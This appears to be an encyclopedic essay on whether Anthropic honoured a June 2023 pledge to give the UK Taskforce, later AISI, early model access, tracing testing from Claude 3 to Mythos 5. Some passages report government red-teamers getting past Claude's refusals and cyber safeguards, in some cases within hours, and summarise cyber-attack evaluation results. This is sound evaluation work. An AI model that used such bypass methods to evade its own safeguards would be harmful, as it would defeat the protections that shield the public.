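# Whether Anthropic kept its June 2023 promise of early model access to the UK Taskforce

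## What was promised in June 2023, and whether it bound Anthropic

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude language models. On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* that Anthropic and two competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models. The government wanted that access for its new Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team of officials and researchers set up to look for dangers in the most capable AI systems. People have argued since 2024 about whether Anthropic kept the promise, largely because neither the government nor the companies seem to have published its terms.

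The government announced the Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, as Computer Weekly reported, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a change they announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. A new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials. According to the Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), the science department had only one frontier AI researcher on its staff in June 2023, so when Sunak gave his speech, hardly anyone in government could have tested a model before its release.

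One reason for a government to want early access was that developers did most of the testing themselves and earned money by releasing models, so ministers worried about companies marking their own homework. If testers find before release that a model gives useful help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack, the developer can still fix it or hold it back. After release, anyone with an account may have found the same thing. Over the longer term, early access also helps officials anticipate new capabilities. In the week of Sunak's speech, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that governments had made AI policy in a hurry after ChatGPT came out because officials could not see new capabilities coming. Companies were also disclosing less. OpenAI, for example, had declined to share the computing power and design behind GPT-4. Access to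 a model that is already on sale helps with research into testing methods, but does much less to serve these other purposes.

### Sunak's sentence

Sunak said the three companies had committed to provide "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said this would help to build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do and what harm it might cause) and help the government understand the opportunities and risks.

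Sunak was describing other people's commitment to give him access. He was also pitching Britain to technology investors and founders as the home of AI safety and a good place to start a company. His sentence may still be true, but it is second-hand evidence of what Anthropic agreed to.

Sunak described the access as "early or priority", so a company that gave either kind would have matched his description. Early access most naturally means access before public release. Anthropic had already given this kind of access to the non-profit ARC Evals, which, as the Frontier AI Taskforce noted, had worked with the company on evaluating its systems before release. Priority access could mean much less, such as a place at the front of the queue or higher usage limits on a model that anyone can buy.

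The phrase "research and safety purposes" does not settle whether the promise covered unreleased models. It covers building and calibrating evaluations, which researchers often do on last year's model, as well as finding out whether a new model is dangerous before its public release, which requires access to the new model.

Sunak left several terms unspecified. He spoke of "models" without saying whether he meant all models, new ones or the most capable ones. He gave no lead time, so a day's notice would fit his words as well as two months' notice. He did not say whether access meant an ordinary chat window, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network, which would let someone run a copy), or something in between. He set no end date, and he did not say that companies had to wait for test results or act on them.

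Observers noticed the pledge's vagueness straight away. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share. Mulani and Whittlestone wrote that the pledge "has yet to be operationalised", but they assumed that it concerned new systems and expected companies to give the government direct access shortly before release. So at least some informed readers took the pledge to mean "early" access and largely ignored the word "priority".

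Two readings of the promise follow from this, and they lead to quite different verdicts on Anthropic:

- **The strong reading:** Anthropic promised access to every major new model before its release. A single major release that UK testers did not see first would break the promise.
- **The weak reading:** Anthropic promised some early or preferential access for research, with no duty covering each release. It would break the promise only by giving the UK nothing beyond what ordinary customers get, or by giving something and then taking it away.

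The words fit the weak reading more comfortably. The strong reading gets its support from what people reported about the talks around the speech.

### What the companies agreed to

Sunak had met the three chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at Downing Street on 24 May 2023. In the joint statement they issued that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the chief executives "agreed to work closely with" the Taskforce. They also discussed voluntary steps their companies were considering, but the statement contains nothing about access to models.

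TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a fuller account more than a year and a half later. It reported that Sunak got each of the three to agree to give his government prerelease access to their latest models, so that the Taskforce could test them for dangers. This is the best evidence for something close to the strong reading, since the June sentence includes neither "prerelease" nor "latest". But TIME gave no source for the sentence about access, though it cited two people with knowledge of the meeting for part of the conversation. "Latest models" could also mean the next one or two, or every one from then on.

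TIME also reported that the government had negotiated the wording of the June announcement with the companies, but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant. TIME called "early or priority access" a vague commitment. If this is right, Sunak did not make the promise up, because the companies knew the wording in advance and accepted it. It also means that an oral understanding about prerelease access, if there was one, had become looser by the time anyone wrote it down. It is not known who loosened it, though a company that wanted flexibility would have had an obvious reason to.

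The negotiations in the months after the speech show that the commitment had not fixed what access the companies would give. The government asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. Giving their most valuable property to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting it from theft. Officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They still worried that company staff might watch the tests and that a company could then adjust a model to pass. Under the compromise TIME described, the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would keep classified information out of their questions.

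Official descriptions of the promise nevertheless became stronger. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". It attributed this to the prime minister's announcement, although Sunak had not used the word "deep".

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models "before they are released" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which implies that the UK already had some access. In the accompanying UK government press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called the agreement "historic", and officials described a plan to test models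 before and after deployment.

The document behind these announcements is much more cautiously worded. *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the UK government, records what ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic, had "recognised" and "acknowledged". They recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and accepted that tests for harmful capabilities should take place before and after deployment. But no clause commits a company to hand over a model to the UK or anyone else.

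The statement's wording about where models are developed particularly weakens the strong reading. It gives governments a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen for frontier models "developed within their countries", and Anthropic develops its models in the United States. On that wording, the US government had the first claim to see them, and the UK would rely on other governments to share results, as they said they planned to. The statement preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever companies deploy a model, but it doesn't give them a right of early access for that purpose.

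In Parliament, ministers described a firmer commitment. In a written statement of 9 November, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the science department welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow pre-deployment testing of their frontier models. On 13 December, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to pre-deployment testing. She said AISI had so far evaluated only some of the previous models because the next generation was not ready.

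Donelan pointed repeatedly to the testing agreement when MPs asked her why the government had no AI bill. She said that a law takes about a year on average, that the next models would arrive within six months, and that the government had already acted to get ahead. So the government was using the companies' word as part of its case for not legislating yet. This makes the agreement's vagueness matter more, because AISI had to rely on the companies' goodwill to see models when a law could have given it a right to see them.

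### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic appears never to have publicly confirmed, corrected or defined the June 2023 commitment. Its related statements from the period don't address it. In a quotation for the Bletchley press release, for example, Amodei welcomed AISI and looked forward to "partnering closely to advance safe and responsible AI", but did not mention access.

Three days later, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) that AISI's technical staff had already begun to "privately test out frontier AI models" from several developers, including Anthropic. This is evidence that the UK had received real access within five months of Sunak's speech. Anthropic called the testing the most technically sophisticated government engagement it had taken part in. It did not say whether the models were unreleased, but Donelan's December remark about "previous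 models" suggests they had already been released.

*Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, part of Anthropic's October 2023 reply to the UK government, describes a programme that had given selected safety researchers preferential access to Claude since 2022, before the model was on sale. An Anthropic employee who had that programme in mind could well have read Sunak's sentence as meaning more access of that kind.

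The company also keeps a public list of its voluntary commitments. The November 2024 version (Anthropic, 2024) lists eight, including commitments made at the White House and at the 2024 Seoul summit. Neither Sunak's announcement nor the Bletchley testing statement is among them. Both this version and a July 2026 update name AISI as one of the outside bodies that test Anthropic's models, but Anthropic relates this work to other commitments. The list shows that Anthropic does not count any June 2023 promise among its formal undertakings, though it cannot establish what Amodei told Sunak in person.

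### Was there a promise to break?

The question became pressing in spring 2024, when Politico reported that Anthropic had released new models without letting AISI test them first. Critics called this a broken commitment, while others asked for evidence that Anthropic had made one.

Their doubts have a solid basis. Nobody has produced a text of the promise, and the one document the companies put their names to, at Bletchley, contains no duty to submit models to AISI. The claim that a firm promise existed comes mostly from Sunak and his ministers, who had reason to present a loose understanding as a diplomatic success. Anthropic's silence may also have an innocent explanation, since a company negotiating access with a government is unlikely to contradict the prime minister in public. If critics punish companies for breaking commitments they never made, companies also have less reason to be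 careful about the ones they do make.

A later official record gives this view a little more support. In 2025 Sunak applied to take a paid advisory post at Anthropic, and ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, replied in a letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The Cabinet Office had told the committee that agreements between Anthropic and the government "took place after you left office", which was in July 2024. This is weak evidence, because the Cabinet Office was referring to two published arrangements from 2025 and was concerned with conflicts of interest, not the history of model testing. Still, a signed agreement from 2023 would have belonged in that letter.

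The counterargument is that a promise does not have to be written down. Officials believed that the companies had committed themselves, and they told Parliament so within days of the summit. Anthropic must have known this. If a company knows that a government is relying on its word and thinks the government has misunderstood, it ought to correct the misunderstanding, even if only in private. If it stays quiet and accepts the credit, it cannot fairly use the exact wording later to deny the commitment.

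This reply works against the claim that Anthropic promised nothing. That claim is very hard to hold given TIME's report that the companies negotiated the June wording and the access that Anthropic itself described in November. The reply is weaker support for the strong reading, because officials did not all understand the agreement in the same way. In June the Downing Street team was unsure what it meant. By September the Taskforce was calling it "deep" access. In 2024 AISI's *Fourth progress report* recorded only that the companies at Bletchley had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". Anthropic may also have corrected ministers privately. There is no sign that it did, but a private correction probably would not have left one.

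Anthropic had no legal obligation to give the Taskforce early access. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute's dealings with the companies were "a purely voluntary regime". Anthropic was still bound by its word to the weak reading, because it had accepted Sunak's phrase before he used it. Amodei probably also gave Sunak reason to expect access to at least some models before their release. The evidence for a promise covering every major model is thinner, and consists of one journalist's reconstruction of a meeting and what ministers later told Parliament. Anthropic could have settled the matter at any time by saying what it had agreed to, so it carries some of the blame for the confusion.

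## The case that Anthropic broke the promise: Claude 3 and the April 2024 report

In the nine months after Sunak's speech, Anthropic released Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 2.1 (November 2023) and the Claude 3 family (March 2024). There is no public record of UK officials testing any of them before release. This alone proves little, because governments and companies often keep such tests quiet. Asked in a January 2026 parliamentary question whether AISI had seen the latest models from Anthropic and others early, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". There is more evidence about Claude 3. Politico reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test its models before release, and the parts of Anthropic's reply that others have quoted contain no denial.

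### What access the UK had in 2023

Claude 2 came out about a month after the speech, when the Taskforce had barely begun hiring. On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its second progress report that the companies had committed in June to "early and deeper access", and that it had been working with them since then "to secure this world first model access". This suggests that the companies had not yet delivered everything officials expected, and makes it very unlikely that the Taskforce had early access to Claude 2 in July. But this is an inference, and no official has said that the Taskforce asked to see Claude 2 early or that Anthropic refused.

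Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit, gave MPs a fuller account a week later, on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said the three companies had already agreed to give access, but officials were still negotiating the agreements, which were "hugely complex" because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The government wanted to test each model in the form the public would get. Chatbot access was enough if the company was going to offer the model that way, but testers needed to be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) if customers would be able to. "That is what we are getting at the moment," Clifford said. He also confirmed that the testers' access was not logged.

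This fits Anthropic's statement, made the same month, that AISI staff had begun testing its models privately. The UK was getting a kind of access that ordinary customers probably did not have, but nothing Clifford said shows that it got Anthropic's models before those customers did.

There is even less evidence about Claude 2.1. It was an update to an existing model, so it could have been one of the "previous models" that Donelan mentioned to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December. But she did not say whether AISI had tested those models before or after release.

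Before Claude 3 was released, Clifford had told MPs that the companies at Bletchley had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing before releasing "the next generation of their models", which he expected in 2024. He called this a continuation of work that had started over the summer, and reminded MPs of Sunak's announcement about the three companies. Clifford's account ties the June promise to testing before release more closely than Sunak's sentence did. He also told MPs that the agreement was non-binding and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

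AISI was also much better prepared for Claude 3 than the Taskforce had been for Claude 2. By February 2024, a month before Claude 3 came out, it had 23 technical researchers. That month its chair, Hogarth, wrote in *AI Safety Institute* (2024), its third progress report, that AISI had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He did not name the models or the companies, so a reader at the time could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was among them.

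### What Politico reported

According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's summary of Politico's April 2024 article, only Google DeepMind had allowed testing of a model, Gemini, before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter told Politico that neither had let AISI test them.

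Anthropic's case was different because its new models were already on sale. Politico wrote that the company, which had released its latest batch in March, had "yet to allow" AISI to test its models before release. If that is right, it applies to Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 as well as Claude 3, and supplies most of what was missing from the earlier record. The passage that readers quoted online attributes the claim about OpenAI and Meta to the four sources, but it is less clear who told Politico about Anthropic. However, Politico also spoke to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and his quoted comments make much more sense if the report was correct.

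Clark said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Critics often quoted only this sentence, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34* did, and on its own it sounds dismissive. Politico also reported Clark as saying that Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do pre-deployment testing. Together, the two statements suggest that Anthropic had not yet provided the access and was still discussing how to do so.

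The remark was still awkward for Anthropic, which had joined the Bletchley statement in favour of such testing five months earlier. Three weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3, its post *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argued that the industry "needs effective third-party testing for frontier AI systems". The post discussed developing a testing regime, which is consistent with Clark's view that nobody had a good one yet. But Anthropic could have let AISI try Claude 3 for a week or two before launch without a finished regime.

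### Why testing before release is difficult

In his quoted comments, Clark did not say what made pre-deployment testing so difficult. The specific difficulties below come from other people and are not Anthropic's stated reasons.

Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had no significant competitor when it spent six months testing GPT-4 before release. He expected much stronger pressure to release the next version early, because each month of testing delays customers' access to a model. The Center for AI Safety noted that unnamed company sources had also mentioned the risk of delay.

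A developer may also adjust a model's training and safeguards until shortly before launch, so an early test can examine a version that is never released, while a test of the final version leaves little time to act on the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued in its 2024 critique *Safety first?* that small changes to a product can have unpredictable effects and may override its safety features. It worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version and the public gets another.

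Security is a further concern, since an unreleased model is a valuable secret and each extra person with access adds some risk of a leak. Company sources also raised this concern, and Clifford gave it as one reason the negotiations were slow. It was a stronger objection to handing over a model's weights than to the chatbot access the UK was asking for.

A company might also face requests for early access from several governments. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic, which is also American, could have made the same argument, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

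Clegg's objection explains little about Claude 3, though it is a reasonable worry about the future. In December 2023 Donelan had told MPs that the UK was the only country with an institute up and running that could evaluate the next generation of models. Even allowing for the fact that she was promoting her own department, Anthropic did not face many governments seeking to test its models in March 2024. AISI did take the problem seriously, and in its fourth progress report that May it proposed a network of national institutes, partly to make testing simpler for companies.

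Google DeepMind's example also weakens the case that early access was impractical. According to Politico, the company gave AISI access even though it too had launch dates, secrets and changing models to worry about. Its London headquarters may have made it easier to build trust with AISI and harder to refuse. Pre-deployment testing was probably hard to do well, as Clark said, but at least one of Anthropic's main competitors had managed some version of it.

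### How critics and MPs responded

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that had worked with the Taskforce in 2023, covered the story and said in its headline that AI labs had failed to uphold their safety commitments to AISI. The original text survives in a copy, the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #34*, which stated as fact that leading labs had "committed to sharing their models before deployment" and that Politico's reporting showed they had not kept these commitments.

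Readers asked for a source, and one suspected that Politico had made the commitment up or that the story had been exaggerated as it was repeated. The author who replied for the Center for AI Safety set out the evidence from Bletchley and conceded that nobody had published the details of any commitment, which "might never have been clear". The author then rewrote the opening but kept the headline. The new opening attributed the commitment to Sunak, quoted his weaker phrase about working together on testing, and said that the reporting "suggests" the commitments had fallen through.

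The author concluded that the companies had probably made some verbal or handshake agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments. The author reasoned in part that a company that had never agreed to anything would surely have told Politico so. When a reader suggested that the informal agreement might have been only the vague Bletchley statement, the author accepted that, if so, the companies had not broken it. This account is fairer than the headline, but the newsletter's advice to policymakers, that AI companies "should not be trusted" to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests, stayed the same when the opening paragraph changed.

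The Ada Lovelace Institute went further on 17 May, writing that voluntary agreements were "fraying" and that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested. It also described the original commitment more firmly than the record supports, saying that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI pre-release access to their latest advanced models before the Bletchley summit. Sunak's June sentence did not mention Microsoft or the latest models.

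The institute's main argument does not depend on that history, though, because it concerns what companies were free to do more than what Anthropic did with Claude 3. Even companies that gave access usually only let testers send prompts to the model through a programming interface, without seeing its training data. If AISI found something alarming, it had no power to delay the release. The institute compared this to testing a drug by the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators legal powers to demand access and to block unsafe products.

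MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were more cautious. In their report of 28 May 2024, they said they were concerned by suggestions that AISI could not get access to unreleased models, which "if true" would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. With an election coming, the committee asked the next government to say which models AISI had tested before deployment, what it had found, and whether developers had made or refused any changes as a result. It also asked for a list of the models AISI had been unable to see, and for the name of any developer that had refused access and its reasons. The committee said that refusing access would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley.

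The accompanying press release, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, omitted the word "reported". In it, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to AISI. His summary made the commitment sound firmer, as did those by the newsletter and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

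The government did little to clear things up. In April, Donelan declined to tell the Commons which models AISI would test before release. *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that her department did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to share. The government published its formal reply to the committee only in January 2025, seven months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model that AISI did test before release.

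### Evidence against Politico's account

AISI's fourth progress report, published a month after Politico's article, was more positive. Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the chancellor had announced in the Budget, and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. He promised to share more later.

This doesn't contradict Politico. Hogarth mentioned one unnamed model, which could have been Gemini, and "engagement" could mean the discussions that Clark had described. In February Hogarth had written of testing "models from leading AI companies", so mentioning only one in May seems, if anything, like a weaker claim, although he may have been repeating the Budget announcement. AISI also had good reasons to be polite. It depended on the companies' goodwill, it was about to open an office in San Francisco near several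 of them, and the UK government was preparing to co-host another AI summit with South Korea that week.

The same report described tests that AISI had run in April on publicly available models. AISI declined to name the models or companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Claude 3 may have been one of the models, but that would show only that AISI had tested it after release, when any customer could do the same.

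A commenter on an online forum challenged Politico's article more directly, saying they had heard privately that it was "very wrong". The commenter's sources were people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic. They had said that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before deployment, and that it was hard to say more because unreleased models are secret.

This claim deserves a little weight, since people inside AISI would know and the explanation for their silence is plausible. But it is anonymous, second-hand and unconfirmed, and the company involved may not have been Anthropic. Another participant in the same discussion remembered hearing from many people in AI policy, some of them at AISI, that the companies had made commitments to give this access. Anyone who uses the first claim to defend Anthropic should give this one similar weight.

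If the sources meant models that were still secret in spring 2024, they did not mean Claude 3, which had been on sale since March. Anthropic may well have been preparing to share Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June. So the insiders could have been right that Politico's account was out of date, even if Politico was right about Claude 3.

### Claude 3 under the two readings

On the strong reading, Anthropic broke its promise in March 2024. Claude 3 was a major new model, AISI was ready to test it, and the best available evidence is that Anthropic released it without letting AISI test it first. Practical difficulties might excuse a short or shallow test, but Anthropic still had to allow some testing to keep its promise.

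If the promise covered every major model from June 2023 on, as in the strong reading, Anthropic had probably already broken it with Claude 2 a month later. Yet no minister or official seems to have complained, and officials spoke about the next generation of models, due in 2024. So even the people who believed most firmly in the commitment seem to have expected it to take effect gradually, once AISI could test models and the two sides had agreed terms. That makes Claude 3 the first real test of the promise, and makes the failure easier to see as a delay.

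On the weak reading, Anthropic did not break its promise. It had let AISI's staff test its models privately by November 2023, apparently on terms that ordinary customers did not get, and there is no sign that it withdrew this access when it released Claude 3. That is just enough to count as "priority" access. But nobody has shown that Anthropic gave the UK any "early" access in the nine months after Sunak used the word. If Amodei led him to expect access to unreleased models, Sunak had good reason to be disappointed.

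## The case that Anthropic kept the promise: UK testing from June 2024 to mid-2026

In June 2024, three months after Claude 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that AISI had tested it before release. This was the first public evidence that Anthropic had given the UK "early" access in the ordinary sense. The case that Anthropic kept its promise, though a year late, rests on this test and others over the next two years.

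### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

AISI tested a "near-final model" before release, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that AISI had completed its tests and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute under an arrangement between the two institutes. The UK thus tested an American model and passed the results to the US, the reverse of what the Bletchley statement had implied for American models.

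Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure a "rare move" and wrote that AISI had apparently received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind by then.

Anthropic did more to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet than its own policy required. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, required the full set of tests only after a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods). Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that, though it outperformed the best Claude 3 model. Anthropic still ran a range of safety tests and gave the model to AISI. It linked this testing to other pledges and did not mention Sunak's announcement, as in its later list of voluntary commitments, but it was now doing what he had said it would do.

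The access was probably shallow, though. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) inferred that AISI had received only "maximally shallow access". He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything better, and noted that its addendum described the techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester with shallow access can't easily tell whether it could have complied, and users have much more time than the tester to find a way round the refusal. Stein-Perlman still thought shallow access was better than nothing.

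His argument relies on Anthropic's silence, but it is plausible, and nothing in the addendum or the launch announcement contradicts it. AISI did have a partial workaround. TIME reported that AISI's testers kept classified information out of the companies' systems by asking about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, since a model that can design advanced experiments with one can do the same with the other. Harmless questions are also less likely to trigger refusals.

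### The joint test of October 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after AISI and its US counterpart had tested it. Much more detail is public about this test because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a long technical report on it. Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The UK did not publish its biology results.

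UK AISI's cyber test used 47 challenges in which the model had to find a string of text hidden in a target system. Experts graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and was counted as solving it if any attempt succeeded. It solved 90% of the 29 challenges suited to a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with little security knowledge, compared with 82% for the June version of the model. At the next level, suited to someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, it solved 36% of 14 challenges, compared with 29%, a difference of one challenge. The model failed all three challenges above that level.

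NIST, the standards agency that housed the US institute, summarised the other results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. These were also mostly modest improvements. In UK AISI's tests, the model succeeded at 66% of software engineering tasks, against 64% for the best comparison model, and at 47% of general reasoning tasks, against 35%. In the US institute's tests, it solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly below the best comparison model's 35%. Both institutes found they could get round the safeguards they tested, and UK AISI could do so "routinely".

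The institutes had the model for only "a limited period", and they did not say how long. In that time they had to try out their tests, fix technical problems, run the full set and review the results. They expected users with more time to get better performance out of the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. They also stressed that they had tested a pre-release version in a few areas, and that their results did not show whether the model was safe to release.

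Still, US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release, in time for it to act on them. It is unclear whether Anthropic did. TIME reported that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often does not disclose what companies have done about its findings. MPs had asked the government for this information, among other things, in May.

Anthropic also announced a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that October. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* covers both models but names the joint test only for Sonnet. Someone who takes the strong reading very literally could count this as a breach, since Haiku matched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tasks. This is a minor concern, because AISI had already tested the original Sonnet and so probably had less to learn from Haiku than from the upgraded Sonnet.

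Pre-launch tests like these were a small part of AISI's work at the time. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported in November 2024 that AISI had evaluated 16 models. TIME could identify only three that AISI had tested before their public launch.

### How the access became deeper

Most customers use a finished model with its safeguards on. A tester with the same access can find out what the public will easily be able to do. To measure the model's underlying capabilities, the tester needs a version without safeguards, which developers often call "helpful-only" because it has little or no training to refuse. Access to several versions during development gives the company more time to fix problems and reduces the risk of the "bait-and-switch" that worried the Ada Lovelace Institute. A company can also share internal security information, such as how its safeguards work and where they have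 failed before, so that testers know where to look.

By September 2025 AISI had access to models at various stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI is the renamed US institute. Anthropic wrote that the work began with consultations and grew into this access over the previous year. It gave government testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, prototypes of new safeguards, records of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on what Claude should refuse. At important moments the two sides were in touch every day.

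Much of this work concerned Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get dangerous help from Claude. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release. They found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic responded to one by redesigning the architecture of its safeguards rather than just patching the flaw. This is much better evidence than anything published about the 2024 tests that early access can make a model safer.

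Anthropic was describing its own openness, and it did not separate what it had given AISI from what it had given CAISI. But AISI supported the main claim in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, where it wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had both provided the "in-depth model access" it needed, including non-public tools and safeguard details.

Stein-Perlman's criticism and Anthropic's later account can both be true, because he was writing about a single test in June 2024 and the deeper access seems to have come afterwards. As far as is known, that access did not include the models' weights, which the companies had refused to hand over in 2023. Irving told TIME in January 2025 that AISI would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

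### Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, which was so much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor, both built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users, while Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release.

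AISI received early development versions of Mythos 5 and chose for itself how to test the model's cyber abilities. Its findings appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions. AISI used simulated computer networks in which the model starts from a given point and has to carry out a long chain of linked attacks to reach a goal, such as stealing data:

- On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, Mythos 5 completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview.
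- On "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 did not succeed at all, and nor had any other model AISI had tested.
- No model completed "Doing Life", a company network with some basic defences such as antivirus software. The furthest that any model got was step 21 of 23, which Mythos 5 reached more consistently than the others.

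AISI judged that both models could attack small company networks with weak security once they had a way in. It noted that its simulations had no human defenders and that nothing happened when a model set off an alarm, so a real attack would often be harder. AISI also helped assess Mythos 5's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and how well people can monitor its written reasoning.

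AISI did this cyber testing of Mythos 5 before release. The system card gives AISI's results for Mythos Preview without dates, so it is unclear whether AISI had that model before Anthropic's partners did. However, Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, so AISI's access to it still counts as priority access.

AISI began testing Fable 5's safeguards before release and was still testing them when Anthropic released the model. It had the final launch version of the safeguards against cyberattacks. Within a few hours, its testers bypassed them for single questions, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to carry out a complete attack. AISI described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window" and said that the time its testers took did not measure how strong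 the safeguards were.

Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway. Other outside testers had found the safeguards very hard to break, and Anthropic said it would keep working with AISI to improve them. The release did not breach the promise even on the strong reading, because Sunak never said that companies had to wait for test results. But a few days of testing are much less useful if the developer releases the model before the testers have finished.

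### The record model by model

The table covers Anthropic's main releases over these two years. "Unconfirmed" means that AISI may or may not have had the model before release.

| Model | Release | Did UK AISI have it before release? | What UK AISI tested | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes, a near-final version | Dangerous capabilities | Anthropic, model card addendum; TIME |
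| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | Yes, for a limited period | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | US AISI and UK AISI, technical report |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Late 2024 | No UK test documented | – | Anthropic, model card addendum |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes | Safeguards | Anthropic, September 2025 post |
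| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Yes | Safeguards | Anthropic, September 2025 post |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | September to November 2025 | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Tested, but timing unconfirmed | Cyber | Anthropic, system card for Mythos 5 |
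| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Spring 2026 | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026, to vetted users | Yes, early versions | Cyber and autonomy; also alignment and monitoring of reasoning | Anthropic, system card |
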